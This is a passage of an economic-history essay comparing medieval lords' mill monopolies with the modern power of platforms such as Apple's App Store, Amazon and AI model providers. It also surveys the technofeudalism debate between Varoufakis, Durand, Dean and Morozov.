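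The lord also had to keep the mill in repair, and a customer whose grain was still waiting after a day or two could take it elsewhere. In 1447 the villagers of Féron, in the county of Hainaut, refused to pay their taxes until the lord's mill worked properly.

Historians disagree about how far lords enforced the custom. Marc Bloch thought they had forced their mills on peasants who would rather have ground their grain by hand at home for free. His best example was St Albans, where the abbot confiscated the townspeople's handmills in 1331 and paved his parlour with the stones. During the revolt of 1381 the townspeople broke up the floor and carried the pieces away. The abbey was still enforcing the custom in 1455, when its bailiff seized the stones of a horse-driven mill that John Chertsey had set up in Watford, according to Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*.

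Richard Holt replied that in England only unfree tenants owed suit of mill, and that lords could fill their mills without much compulsion. Langdon showed that free tenants often owed it as well and called the custom pervasive. But he estimated that manorial mills made up only about 40 per cent of the milling sector south of the Humber in the fourteenth century. The rest were town mills, mills that tenants held by inheritance, and horse mills and handmills in private houses. So a tenant might owe suit to one mill and still have several others within reach.

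Where a lord did control all the milling, it paid well. In 1237 the mills of Chester, which had a monopoly over the city, were let for £100. That was half of the earl's revenue from Chester and more than twenty times the rent of most mills, according to British History Online.

### A year's accounts

Richard at Mere, the villein at Borley, had about 12 quarters of grain a year after setting aside seed. If his family ate six of them, or 48 bushels, a toll of one sixteenth would have taken three bushels, worth 18d at 4s a quarter. That was about 3 per cent of the 12 quarters, and less than a tenth of the 16s he owed the lord in other ways.

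Richard could have ground the grain at home. If a bushel took seven hours on a handmill, 48 bushels took 336 hours, or about 34 working days, to save 18d. Even at a penny a day, his labour was worth more than the toll, which supports Holt's view that most people would have gone to the mill anyway. A rival mill that took one twentieth would have saved him less than 4d a year, and a single fine for using it would have cost him 6d. To get away from the miller, he would have had to give up his land. Thomas Canon paid 40s to take over a holding at Cuxham, more than 26 years of Richard's toll.

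A small developer today might sell $100,000 worth of digital goods a year inside an iPhone app, in 10,000 purchases of $10. Apple takes 15 per cent of sales from developers who earn less than $1 million a year from its store, and 30 per cent from most larger ones. If the developer sells through a website instead, a card processor typically charges 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents a purchase, or $5,900 for the year. The table shows what the developer keeps in the United States, before tax and Apple's $99 membership fee.

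| How customers pay | Apple takes | Card processor takes | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, through Apple | $15,000 | Nothing extra | $85,000 |
| By a link to a website, January 2024 to April 2025 | $12,000 | $5,900 | $82,100 |
| By a link to a website, late 2026 | $0 | $5,900 | $94,100 |
| By a link to a website, at the rate Apple proposed in August 2026 | $5,000 | $5,900 | $89,100 |

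These figures assume that nobody gives up on the way to the website. With no commission on links, the developer gains if fewer than about one customer in ten gives up. At the proposed rate, the gain disappears if about one in twenty does.

Apple therefore takes a much larger share of the developer's sales than the miller took of Richard's crop, and the alternatives matter more. A developer who gives up the iPhone saves the $15,000 commission but loses the remaining $85,000, except for what they earn from customers who follow them to another device. But the developer keeps the code and can rewrite the app for Android phones, while Richard would have lost his farm.

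Amazon charges the businesses that sell on its site even more, though it also does more for them. It takes between 8 and 15 per cent of the price of most goods. Many sellers also pay it to store, pack and deliver their stock, which is the usual way to qualify for Prime delivery. Many also pay for advertisements that put their products near the top of the search results. In a 2023 antitrust complaint, the Federal Trade Commission put the total at close to half of many sellers' revenue. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns against Amazon's power, estimated that the average share rose from 19 per cent in 2014 to 45 per cent in early 2023.

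A large part of the half of sellers' revenue that Amazon takes pays for warehouses and vans, so it isn't directly comparable with Apple's 30 per cent. The FTC's complaint also accuses Amazon of making sellers hard to find on its site if they offer lower prices elsewhere, which is more like the lord's mill. Amazon denies breaking the law and points out that its delivery service is optional. The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027.

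### Epic against Apple

Epic Games, the American company that makes the game Fortnite, deliberately broke Apple's rules to challenge them. On the morning of 13 August 2020 it switched on a cheaper way for iPhone players to pay it directly. Apple removed the game from the App Store within hours, and Epic sued later that day, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

Epic accused Apple of monopolising the distribution of apps on its own devices. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers instead defined the market as mobile game transactions. Apple had more than 55 per cent of that market and very high profit margins, but she did not think this proved an illegal monopoly. She still criticised Apple's 30 per cent commission. In passages quoted in PC Gamer's *Epic wins big in Apple trial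 verdict* (2021), she wrote that Apple had set it "almost by accident" and kept it through market power.

Epic won only one of its claims, under California's law against unfair competition. Apple had forbidden developers to tell users inside an app that they could pay elsewhere, and the judge ordered it to allow buttons and links that did so. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2021), Epic had to pay Apple 30 per cent of the $12.2 million it had collected directly between August and October 2020, or about $3.65 million, and the same share of anything it had collected since.

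The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple allowed links but charged a 27 per cent commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. Card processing cost developers more than the 3 percentage points they saved on commission, so a sale through a link cost them more than a sale through Apple. Apple also dictated the wording and appearance of the links and showed users a full-screen warning that they were about to visit an "external website". The appeal court later wrote that Apple's staff had picked that phrase because it "sounds scary" (opinion reprinted in Apple's petition to the Supreme Court, 2026). The trial judge found no evidence that any developer had sold through links on these terms.

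On 30 April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court, banned it from taking any commission on purchases outside an app, and referred the company and one of its executives for criminal investigation. Fortnite returned to American iPhones the next month, after nearly five years away.

In December 2025 the appeal court upheld the contempt finding. Its judges compared the 27 per cent commission with Maryland's attempt in the 1810s to tax the Bank of the United States, which the Supreme Court stopped because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". Morris Cohen had also likened a company's income to the proceeds of a tax, but the appeal judges' point was narrower. They held that a high enough fee has the same effect as the prohibition it replaces, without treating Apple as a government. They also thought a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. Apple could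 charge what it really needed to coordinate the links, plus something for the use of its technology, once the trial judge had approved a rate.

In August 2026 Apple proposed commissions of 15 per cent for most larger developers, 10 per cent for subscription renewals and some special programmes, and 5 per cent for small businesses, according to MacDailyNews' *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown* (2026). Epic thinks the right figure may be close to zero. Until the judge decides, Apple collects nothing on these purchases in the United States.

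The Supreme Court has agreed to review the contempt finding, and the docket in *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) sets the hearing for 11 January 2027. The question is whether a court can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order that did not mention the conduct at issue. The 2021 order never mentioned commissions. Apple also asked the justices to decide whether a case brought by one company could protect every developer, but they declined to take up that question.

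MacDailyNews, an openly pro-Apple site, argues that the whole case is absurd because the store belongs to Apple, which pays for app review, fraud protection and payment systems. This is the best argument for the commission, and lords made it too. At Bovey Tracey, the lord had spent £100 on a third mill around 1600, and his supporters said that villagers were obliged to use his mills in return. The need to pay for the mill justifies a charge for grinding, but it does not explain why the villagers could not choose another miller.

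### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers" in advance, without waiting for a developer to sue. Gatekeepers are very large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. The European Commission named Apple as one in September 2023. In January 2024 Apple announced that people in the EU could install apps from rival stores and introduced new charges at the same time, as Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) recounts.

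One of these was a fee of €0.50 a year for each installation after the first million. A free app with three million European users would have owed €1 million a year even if it earned nothing, so its developer had good reason to stay on Apple's old terms. Like the 27 per cent commission in America, the fee made it expensive for developers to use their new freedom.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers. The fine equalled about half a day of Apple's worldwide sales, so it probably put less pressure on Apple than the order that came with it. The act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's yearly turnover.

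Apple (2026) announced new European terms in August, which took effect on 1 October:

| How the app is sold in the EU | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, paid through Apple | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, paid through another processor in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, paid on a linked website | 15% | 10% |
| Another store or the web | 5% | No lower rate |

The 5 per cent commission replaces the fee for each installation, so a free app with no digital sales now owes nothing. The Commission welcomed the changes and said it would monitor them. A small developer who pays a separate card processor still saves little or nothing compared with Apple's 15 per cent. Leaving the App Store saves more, but Apple still checks those apps for serious threats before they can run on iPhones, and it decides which companies qualify to open a rival store. Apple resembles a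 lord who lets villagers use other mills but keeps a small share of the flour and the right to inspect the millstones.

### Whose court hears the complaint

Apple makes the App Store's rules, judges whether developers have broken them and carries out the penalty. It reviewed about 7.8 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million. A developer who disagrees can appeal to the App Review Board, which Apple also runs. A villein who contested a fine for using the wrong mill was in a similar position, because the lord's steward generally presided over the case.

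The main difference is that outsiders can overrule Apple. In March 2024 Apple closed an account that Epic's Swedish subsidiary needed to open a European app store, saying it could not trust Epic. The European Commission started asking questions, and Apple restored the account two days later. A fourteenth-century villein had nobody comparable to turn to. He could refuse to pay, as some did, or hope the jury of his neighbours would be lenient.

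An outside court does not always help, however. Thomas Southcott, the lord of Bovey Tracey, tried to stop people there from using a rival mill that John Skirdon had built on the Pullabrook estate. The case went to the Court of Exchequer, a royal court that dealt with matters affecting the Crown's income. The Crown received a yearly rent from Southcott's mills, and in 1599 the court ordered everyone to use them unless their grain had waited 24 hours to be ground.

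About sixty inhabitants complained to the sheriff of Devon. Their spokesman said that the order had made them "bond slaves" though they were "free borne". In 1601 they asked the Exchequer to reverse it so that they could take their grain wherever they got the most and best flour for their money. Epic wants roughly the same freedom for people who buy things in games. The lord treasurer called the petition "factious" and kept the order in place. Winter found four such decrees in the lords' favour, the last of them in 1732.

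The inhabitants did better outside the courtroom. Southcott said he had spent £500 on lawsuits, and in about 1608 he sold the manor to get away from the complaints. In 1706 a jury of local people in the town's own court declared that they knew of no such custom. One juror, a baker named Bartholomew Prowse, had testified earlier that Pullabrook's lower toll saved him enough in a year to pay his house rent. The Exchequer kept upholding the custom, but by then people could buy ready-ground flour in the market, and the lawsuits ended in the mid-eighteenth century.

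The content of the law therefore protects developers more than the existence of a higher court does. The Exchequer enforced the owner's monopoly because custom gave him one. Apple lost on one point because California had a law against unfair competition, and it changed its European terms because of an act passed to regulate companies like it. Both remedies have also been slow. The first trial left Apple's commission almost unchanged, and few developers could have paid for the next five years of litigation. Skirdon could not afford to keep fighting Southcott either. He spent eight weeks in prison for slandering court officials and ended up deep in debt.

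### Access to AI models

Companies that build software on AI models usually rent them. Their programs send text to the AI company's computers, and the AI company charges for each token (about three quarters of a word) sent or received. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it launched in March 2023. GPT-5, which was far more capable, cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. A company that sent a billion tokens a year and received 200 million back would have paid $42,000 a year at GPT-4's prices and $3,250 at GPT-5's.

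Apple's standard commission in the United States has been 30 per cent since the store opened in 2008. The price of AI, by contrast, fell because developers could choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and many programs can switch from one company's model to another's with modest changes. AI companies' charge per token also roughly follows their computing costs, while Apple's commission, like the miller's toll, is a share of what the customer produces. AI companies may start taking a share too. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company expected licensing and payment by results to give it a share of the value created with its models, for example in drug discovery.

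The AI companies' power resembles that of the lord with his mill more in control over access than in control over prices. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms. Windsurf survived because its customers could still use other models, and some could connect their own Anthropic accounts. A firm that depended on one model would have been in more trouble than a tenant whose miller turned him away, because the tenant could take his grain to another mill after a day.

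A customer whose account is cancelled can sue, but must show that the company broke a contract the company wrote. OpenAI's terms also require private arbitration for most disputes with American users. Arbitration is better than a steward's court because the arbitrator does not work for OpenAI, but a decision there does not protect other customers the way Gonzalez Rogers's order protected developers who had never sued.

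The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using the service to develop competing models. The companies have a reasonable case, since training a strong model costs a great deal and a rival can copy much of its ability cheaply by training on its answers. But the restriction also protects companies that trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and it can stop a customer from becoming a competitor. In the 1690s a later lord of Bovey Tracey, William Stawell, went further to protect his mills. He bought the Pullabrook mills, demolished them, and put a clause in the estate's lease forbidding the leaseholder to rebuild them.

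An AI company cannot buy every rival or send a bailiff to seize a competing model from a customer's office. Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run them. Such a model is the nearest modern equivalent of a handmill. Its users have to supply the computers and the skill, and it is usually weaker than the best models for rent. But they pay no toll, and no supplier can switch it off.

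## The technofeudal thesis that rent has replaced profit

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, has extended complaints like those against the App Store to the whole economy. In his 2023 book *Technofeudalism* he argues that capitalism is over. He says the owners of digital platforms now live on rent, charging others for access as feudal lords did, and that the companies that still make things for profit have become their vassals. The French economist Cédric Durand published a similar argument in 2020, and the American political theorist Jodi Dean has made another.

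### Varoufakis's argument

Varoufakis starts from a new kind of capital. People built looms, tractors and industrial robots to produce goods. In *Quantity to Quality*, an interview in New Left Review, he says that technology companies have also built machines to change how people behave. He calls these machines cloud capital.

One of Varoufakis's examples is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which he discusses in ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, the full text of his August 2026 article for the magazine Jacobin. People ask Alexa to turn off the lights or order milk, and in doing so train it to know their habits. Once they trust its advice, it recommends an electric bicycle and offers to buy it for them. Amazon had no part in making the bicycle but keeps up to 40 per cent of the price. Varoufakis calls this income cloud rent.

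Suppose the bicycle sells for $1,000 and costs its maker $550 in wages, parts and wear on machinery. A direct sale would bring a profit of $450, but if Amazon takes $400, the maker keeps $50. Varoufakis argues that manufacturers in this position have almost nothing left to reinvest, so the rent deprives manufacturing of investment. But only the part of the $400 that exceeds the cost of selling the bicycle is rent, so the size of the fee alone does not prove his claim. Ordinary bicycle shops also keep about a third of the price, and part of what sellers pay Amazon often covers storage and delivery.

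Users help to build cloud capital without pay. Much of Instagram's value, for example, comes from the photos and videos people post. By contrast, a textile manufacturer who wanted a steam engine had to buy it from someone like James Watt, who had to pay the workers who made it. Varoufakis calls these unpaid users "cloud serfs", and he calls Uber drivers and other paid workers directed by algorithms "cloud proles".

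Critics reply that users, unlike serfs, can leave. Varoufakis answers that this freedom is only formal, like the freedom of Marx's factory worker, because every post, purchase and rating makes it harder to go elsewhere. Most Instagram users who left would indeed lose contacts and an audience, but not their living. They can also join TikTok without leaving Instagram. The comparison with serfs better fits an Uber driver who has borrowed to buy a car and has to keep driving to repay the loan.

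Varoufakis attributes the rise of cloud capital partly to central-bank money. By his count, states created $35 trillion between 2009 and 2023 in response to the financial crisis and its aftermath. Governments meanwhile cut spending, so customers had less money and most firms had little reason to build factories. Investors put the new money into property and technology companies. The technology companies spent it on server farms, fibre-optic cables, warehouses and AI laboratories, according to *Have We Entered a New Feudal Era*, a review of his book in Foreign Policy In Focus. This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Google and Facebook were already very profitable and paid for most of their data centres out of their own earnings. Cheap money mattered much more to Uber, which lost roughly $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023.

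Varoufakis denies that Amazon's website is a market. In a market, he says, buyers and sellers can deal with each other directly, but on Amazon an algorithm decides who meets whom. He compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry, except that Amazon plans for its owners' benefit. *Can We Escape AI Slavery* (Varoufakis 2026) gives the example of the grocery service Instacart, whose software made prices hard to compare by setting different prices for different shoppers. Instacart ended those price tests in December 2025, after investigators found prices up to 23 per cent apart for the same item in the same shop.

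Yanis Varoufakis calls platforms "cloud fiefs", but he uses "fief" loosely, since Amazon's shoppers and sellers do not owe the company a vassal's service.

### Durand's toll and Dean's private law

Durand puts less weight on changing people's behaviour and more on monopolies of knowledge. His book, published in English in 2024, describes four kinds of rent. A company can collect rent from patents and copyrights, from a system that a whole supply chain has to use (such as Walmart's), from data that nobody else has, or from owning the part of a product that costs almost nothing to copy. If sales of a phone double, for example, the assembler has to hire workers and buy machines, while the owner of the software makes more copies for almost nothing and so takes a growing share of the gains.

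Durand is also the most careful of the three about the medieval comparison. *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (Durand 2022) uses the French medievalist Guy Bois's definition of the feudal economy, which has two parts: peasant households produced separately and on a small scale, and lords took a levy from them by political force. Durand accepts that the first part does not fit today's economy at all, since people now depend on vast networks of other people's work, but he thinks the second part does. In his account, a platform's income is closer to a road toll than to the price of a product, because the company controls the system through which other people deal with each other.

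Dean's "neofeudalism" is more political. In *Capital's Grave* (2025), she recalls that she first thought it was "nuts" when the writer McKenzie Wark argued that something worse had already replaced capitalism. She changed her mind partly because of companies like Uber. An Uber driver owns the car, as a medieval craftsman owned his tools, but cannot reach passengers without paying Uber. In *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism*, she also counts the growth of service work as a feudal tendency.

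Dean also adapts Perry Anderson's idea of parcelised sovereignty, arguing that private rules are displacing public law through compulsory arbitration, confidentiality agreements and non-compete clauses. These rules do take disputes away from public judges. But a company that wins in arbitration still needs a public court to enforce the decision if the loser refuses to pay, whereas the prior who kept a gallows at Borley could carry out a sentence there without such help. A legislature can also forbid such clauses, as California did with most non-competes.

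Other writers had made the more modest claim that particular feudal features had come back, which is easier to show than the end of capitalism. In 1962 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote of the "refeudalisation" of public debate. He thought the citizens who argued in London's early coffee houses had briefly escaped the control of the powerful, and that advertising and commercial media had restored that control. The French legal theorist Alain Supiot later argued that people's rights were coming to depend on their ties to others in a network instead of on a law that is the same for everyone. The German sociologist Sighard Neckel used "refeudalisation" for the return of oligarchs and poorly paid service work.

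The right uses the word too. Joel Kotkin, who compared technology magnates to King John's barons, published *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* in 2020. The American blogger Curtis Yarvin welcomes the prospect of neo-feudalism. Varoufakis was surprised to find Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among his admirers.

### Morozov's case that this is still capitalism

Evgeny Morozov's 2022 essay is the most thorough reply to the technofeudal writers. He argues that they see force and plunder in the modern economy and conclude that it is turning feudal because they underestimate how much capitalism has relied on both. For Robert Brenner, capitalists get rich by competing and innovating, and violence only helped to set the system up. The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein thought that rich countries had always depended on taking resources from poor ones. Morozov sides with Wallerstein,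 and quotes Marx on the slavery and colonial conquest that accompanied early capitalism. If capitalists have always used force, their use of it today does not show that capitalism has ended.

Dean replied in the New Left Review essay "Same As It Ever Was?" that if taking things by force is a permanent feature of every economy, the difference between feudalism and capitalism disappears. This is a fair objection to Morozov's broadest statements, but it does not show that Uber is feudal. Uber's drivers need customers and money, and no official forces them to work if they stop driving.

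Morozov's second argument is that the platforms produce something. He compares Google with the music-streaming company Spotify. Both offer a free service and sell users' attention to advertisers. Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Spotify has to pay record companies for music, but Google does not pay most websites for the pages it indexes and shows in its results. Morozov thinks this free raw material explains Google's profits better than its user data does. In Spotify's business, the record companies are the rentiers, people who live on rent.

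Spotify has since made its first full-year profit, in 2024, though it still paid the music industry about $10 billion that year. Morozov's comparison probably understates the value of Google's data and its huge number of users, which make its advertising more effective. But it shows that a company can collect data from all its users and still lose money.

Varoufakis answers that Google's search results are not commodities in Marx's sense, because nobody buys them. He therefore calls the machines behind them unproductive and classes the income as rent. Television stations also gave programmes away to sell advertising, and he accepts that they were capitalist businesses. He says Google differs because the exchange between its machines and each user is two-way. That explains why Google's advertisements work better than television's, but not why selling them should count as rent when a station's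 advertising sales did not.

Morozov's third argument is that companies with few or no workers can still earn profit. Some theorists assume that an automated company's income must be rent, since Marx held that only labour creates new value. But Marx also thought that competition spreads profit across all businesses in proportion to the money invested. Suppose two owners each invest $100. One runs an automatic car wash with no staff, and the other employs people whose work adds $40 beyond their wages. Investors would move money into the second kind of business, and competition would lower its prices until both owners earned about $20 in profit.

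Several critics extended the argument in 2025. *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into “Neofeudalism”*, written for Jacobin by David Addison and Merle Eisenberg, historians of late antiquity and the Middle Ages, describes a shift within capitalism, a view that Modern Medieval endorsed. *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism*, in the journal Catalyst, rejects the technofeudal thesis, as its title indicates. In *Digital Lords or Capitalist Titans*, published by Developing Economics, the Indonesian researcher Arif Novianto argues that drivers for Uber or its Indonesian rival Gojek depend on a platform but aren't legally bound to it, and that capitalism has always controlled workers this way. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay in American Affairs, adds that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades and that French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s.

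*Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* also objects to calling every unusually high profit a rent. Nobody can produce more land, so a landlord can charge for it without having made anything. But a company has to build its platform, and another company can build a second one. The distinction is sound, though a second platform may be useless if all the customers are on the first.

The dispute is partly political. Morozov and Novianto worry that calling the problem feudal makes ordinary capitalism look innocent, so that people will settle for more competition instead of demanding a different system. Varoufakis denies that he is defending capitalism and wants society to own both kinds of capital. The argument has practical effects in France, where Durand's ideas have influenced Jean-Luc Mélenchon's left-wing party. Delamangue, in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, complains that the party has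 put "the people" in the place Marxists give to workers.

The writers also disagree about whether the companies or the state has more power. Morozov points to Silicon Valley's long ties with the Pentagon, which conflict with a picture of weak states and powerful lords. When technology billionaires lined up at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, some people saw them taking over the government. Others thought they had come to pay tribute, as Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) recounts. A quarrel five months later partly supported both views. Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump left the contracts in place. Each needed the other, as a king and a great baron did, but Musk's business depended on contracts that the government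 could decline to renew.

### Profits and investment

Varoufakis admits that the claim in his title is hard to measure, because company accounts do not separate rent from profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together made about $550 billion in operating profit in their 2025 financial years, while total American corporate profits were roughly $4 trillion. Even if all of the five companies' profit were rent, it would equal only about 14 per cent of the total, and much of it comes from selling phones, software and computing power, often abroad. Other platforms, banks and landlords also collect rent, though landlords did so long before the cloud existed.

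Varoufakis replies that capitalism was also a small part of the British economy in the 1770s, when Adam Smith recognised its importance. Smith turned out to be right, but the comparison supports a forecast, whereas the book's subtitle presents capitalism as already dead.

Profit margins, the share of sales left after costs, give some support to the rent thesis. In 2025 Microsoft's operating margin was about 46 per cent, Meta's 41 and Alphabet's 32, while Walmart's was about 4. Margins that stay this high for years suggest that competitors cannot enter the market. But the margins do not follow Varoufakis's distinction between cloud rent and ordinary profit. The chip designer Nvidia, which has no platform of cloud serfs, had a margin of about 60 per cent. Amazon earned a margin of about 35 per cent on renting out computers, which Varoufakis counts as ordinary capitalism. In some recent years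 its online shops outside North America earned less than a tenth of that margin.

Amazon's shops may still collect a good deal of rent. In 2024 the company earned about $56 billion from advertising, mostly from its sellers. Its North American and international shops together made about $29 billion in operating profit, so without the advertising revenue they might well have made a loss. Some of the sellers' money therefore seems to pay for cheap delivery and low prices for shoppers.

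Morozov's main evidence that technology companies are not lords is how much they invest. In an August 2025 article in Le Monde diplomatique, he noted that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Their total spending on buildings and equipment in 2025 came to about $400 billion. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone forecast spending roughly $500 billion that year.

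Alphabet's share of this spending in 2025 was $91 billion, or 23 per cent of its sales. A cloud company that stops building data centres soon has to turn customers away. English medieval lords, by the estimates of the historians Michael Postan and Rodney Hilton, rarely reinvested more than about 5 per cent of their income in their estates. They had less reason to invest, because a neighbour who grew cheaper grain could not take away their rents or court fines, and a lord who wanted more income could acquire more land or try to charge his tenants more.

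Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us*, answers that feudal lords also spent heavily to outdo each other, on fortifications, wars and parties, so large spending can be a sign of predation. This is a good point about some of the technology companies' spending. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to Apple and other companies to be the default search engine on their devices. Like fortifications, those payments protected Google's income without improving its product. Spending on data centres is different because other businesses rent them to run payrolls, design products and sell software, whereas a lord's fortifications did not increase the harvest.

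Durand also argues that investment by the big technology companies comes at everyone else's expense. Private investment, after allowing for wear and tear, collapsed in the United States, Britain and the euro area after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024. Productivity growth has slowed since the mid-1990s. But his earlier figures show investment in rich countries falling as a share of their economies since the 1970s, long before Google existed. He accepts that finance, inequality and government policy matter too, and he does not separate their effects from those of platform fees. His evidence that the most profitable American companies have pulled away from the rest is stronger. Profits at the 90th percentile were about twice the median in the 1970s and more than six times by 2017.

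In his 2026 article, Varoufakis largely abandons the comparison with an idle lord. He accepts that the platforms invest on a gigantic scale and that their owners are as driven as Henry Ford was. He says that nobody is returning to feudalism and that rent has always been part of capitalism. He still compares the owners with lords because they control access and users have difficulty leaving. Durand also makes his thesis conditional. He thinks the system will have changed when taking income through control outweighs earning it through production, and he said in 2022 that the evidence was still uncertain.

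### How long a lead lasts

A lord's mill could go without a rival for centuries. Durand admits that a platform can lose its dominance much faster, citing MySpace, the most visited website in the United States in 2006, which Facebook soon displaced. Varoufakis calls such contests rivalry rather than market competition. He says that medieval lords also poached each other's peasants, and that TikTok did not beat Instagram by charging less.

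Companies that sell access to AI models compete on price and quality, as the steep fall in the price per token shows. They also lose their leads quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed ahead until March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. First place then changed hands several times in 2024 and 2025, mostly between OpenAI and Google. The best models' lead over those that anyone can download also shrank. The research group Epoch AI estimated that lead at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025.

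Varoufakis agrees that selling access to AI models is ordinary capitalism. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap model matched the best American ones so closely in January 2025 that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. He predicts that AI companies will therefore stop relying on subscriptions and turn their models into assistants that recommend products and take a share of the sale. An assistant that remembers years of someone's conversations would be very hard to leave, and he compares switching to a divorce.

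There are signs of such a shift. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, charging sellers a fee, and in early 2026 it began testing advertisements. ChatGPT kept far more users than its rivals while their models were overtaking its own, so habit already protects it to some extent. Google has handled around 90 per cent of the world's web searches for well over a decade. If the market for AI assistants develops like the one for search, the company with the most users could collect rent for a long time without having the best model. But for now, users can switch assistants in a minute and usually take a copy of their old conversations with them.

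AI companies could also end up paying rent to the owners of the computers they use. Varoufakis notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two thirds of the world's cloud capacity, and that any new company with serious ambitions in AI needs access to it. Cloud capacity is a more plausible source of lasting rent than the models, because a data centre costs billions and takes years to build. But the three companies compete with each other for customers, and Amazon's share of the market fell from about a third in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2025.

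### Whether training data are enclosed land

Some critics say that technology companies have enclosed people's data as English landowners enclosed the commons. The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff goes further and compares users to native peoples who have lost their land. Many people make the same charge of enclosure about the books, articles and forum posts used to train AI models.

Varoufakis denies that data are the new land. If they were, he argues, a law giving people full ownership of their data would end the platforms' power. He instead uses the word enclosure for online identity, because people often cannot do business on the internet until a bank or a company such as Google confirms who they are.

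*Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* gives three reasons against the comparison. One family could live partly off a common, but one person's data are worth almost nothing until combined with other people's. Nature provided the pasture, while people created the data. And enclosure helped create capitalism in England, so a new enclosure would be a sign of more capitalism, not a return to feudalism.

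A more basic difference is that copying does not use anything up. A villager's cow could no longer graze on a common at Barton-upon-Humber after a landowner fenced it, but a web page that an AI company copies is still there for its readers and for other AI companies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes an enormous archive of web pages that anyone can download. OpenAI took most of the text for GPT-3 from it, and its competitors used it too.

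A journalist may lose readers to a chatbot that answers questions using her articles, and get none of the income. She still has her work, so this is more like unpaid use of it than the loss of a field, and the courts have begun to treat it as a copyright question. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies.

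The real restrictions on copying text from the web came later, and website owners imposed most of them. Reddit, a discussion site, began charging for bulk access to its users' posts in 2023, and Google reportedly agreed to pay it $60 million a year. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, found in 2024 that website owners had, within a single year, restricted access to more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites in one widely used collection. Companies that had already copied the web kept their copies, while a newcomer now has to pay, ask permission or ignore the owners' wishes. The established companies' advantage resembles rent, but only as long as old text is valuable and new models need it.

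Private data are more like enclosed land. Nobody outside OpenAI can download the billions of conversations people have had with ChatGPT, and the company can use many of them to improve its models unless users object. But users still have their own conversations, and competitors can collect new ones if they attract enough people.

The public stock of knowledge could also shrink without anyone fencing it off, if people contribute less to it. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. They found that although Stack Overflow's old answers stayed online, activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, presumably because programmers were asking the chatbot instead.

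## An economy in which AI does all the work

Every owner in the earlier cases needed other people. Merton College needed villagers to bring in its harvest, George Pullman needed men to build his railway cars, and even the platforms that Varoufakis calls fiefs need sellers, drivers and users. Some writers on AI have asked what would happen if owners no longer needed anyone. They imagine full automation, in which machines can do all paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people.

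In the widely discussed *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that if AI did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. They argue that unless governments all over the world taxed capital heavily, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

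### Why more machines have meant higher wages

The title refers to Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), where he argued that large fortunes grow faster than small ones because the rich save more of their income and earn more on what they save. Part of his evidence came from American university endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10.2 per cent a year after inflation and costs, while endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. Over thirty years, a fund that spent nothing would have grown about eighteenfold at the first rate and sixfold at the second.

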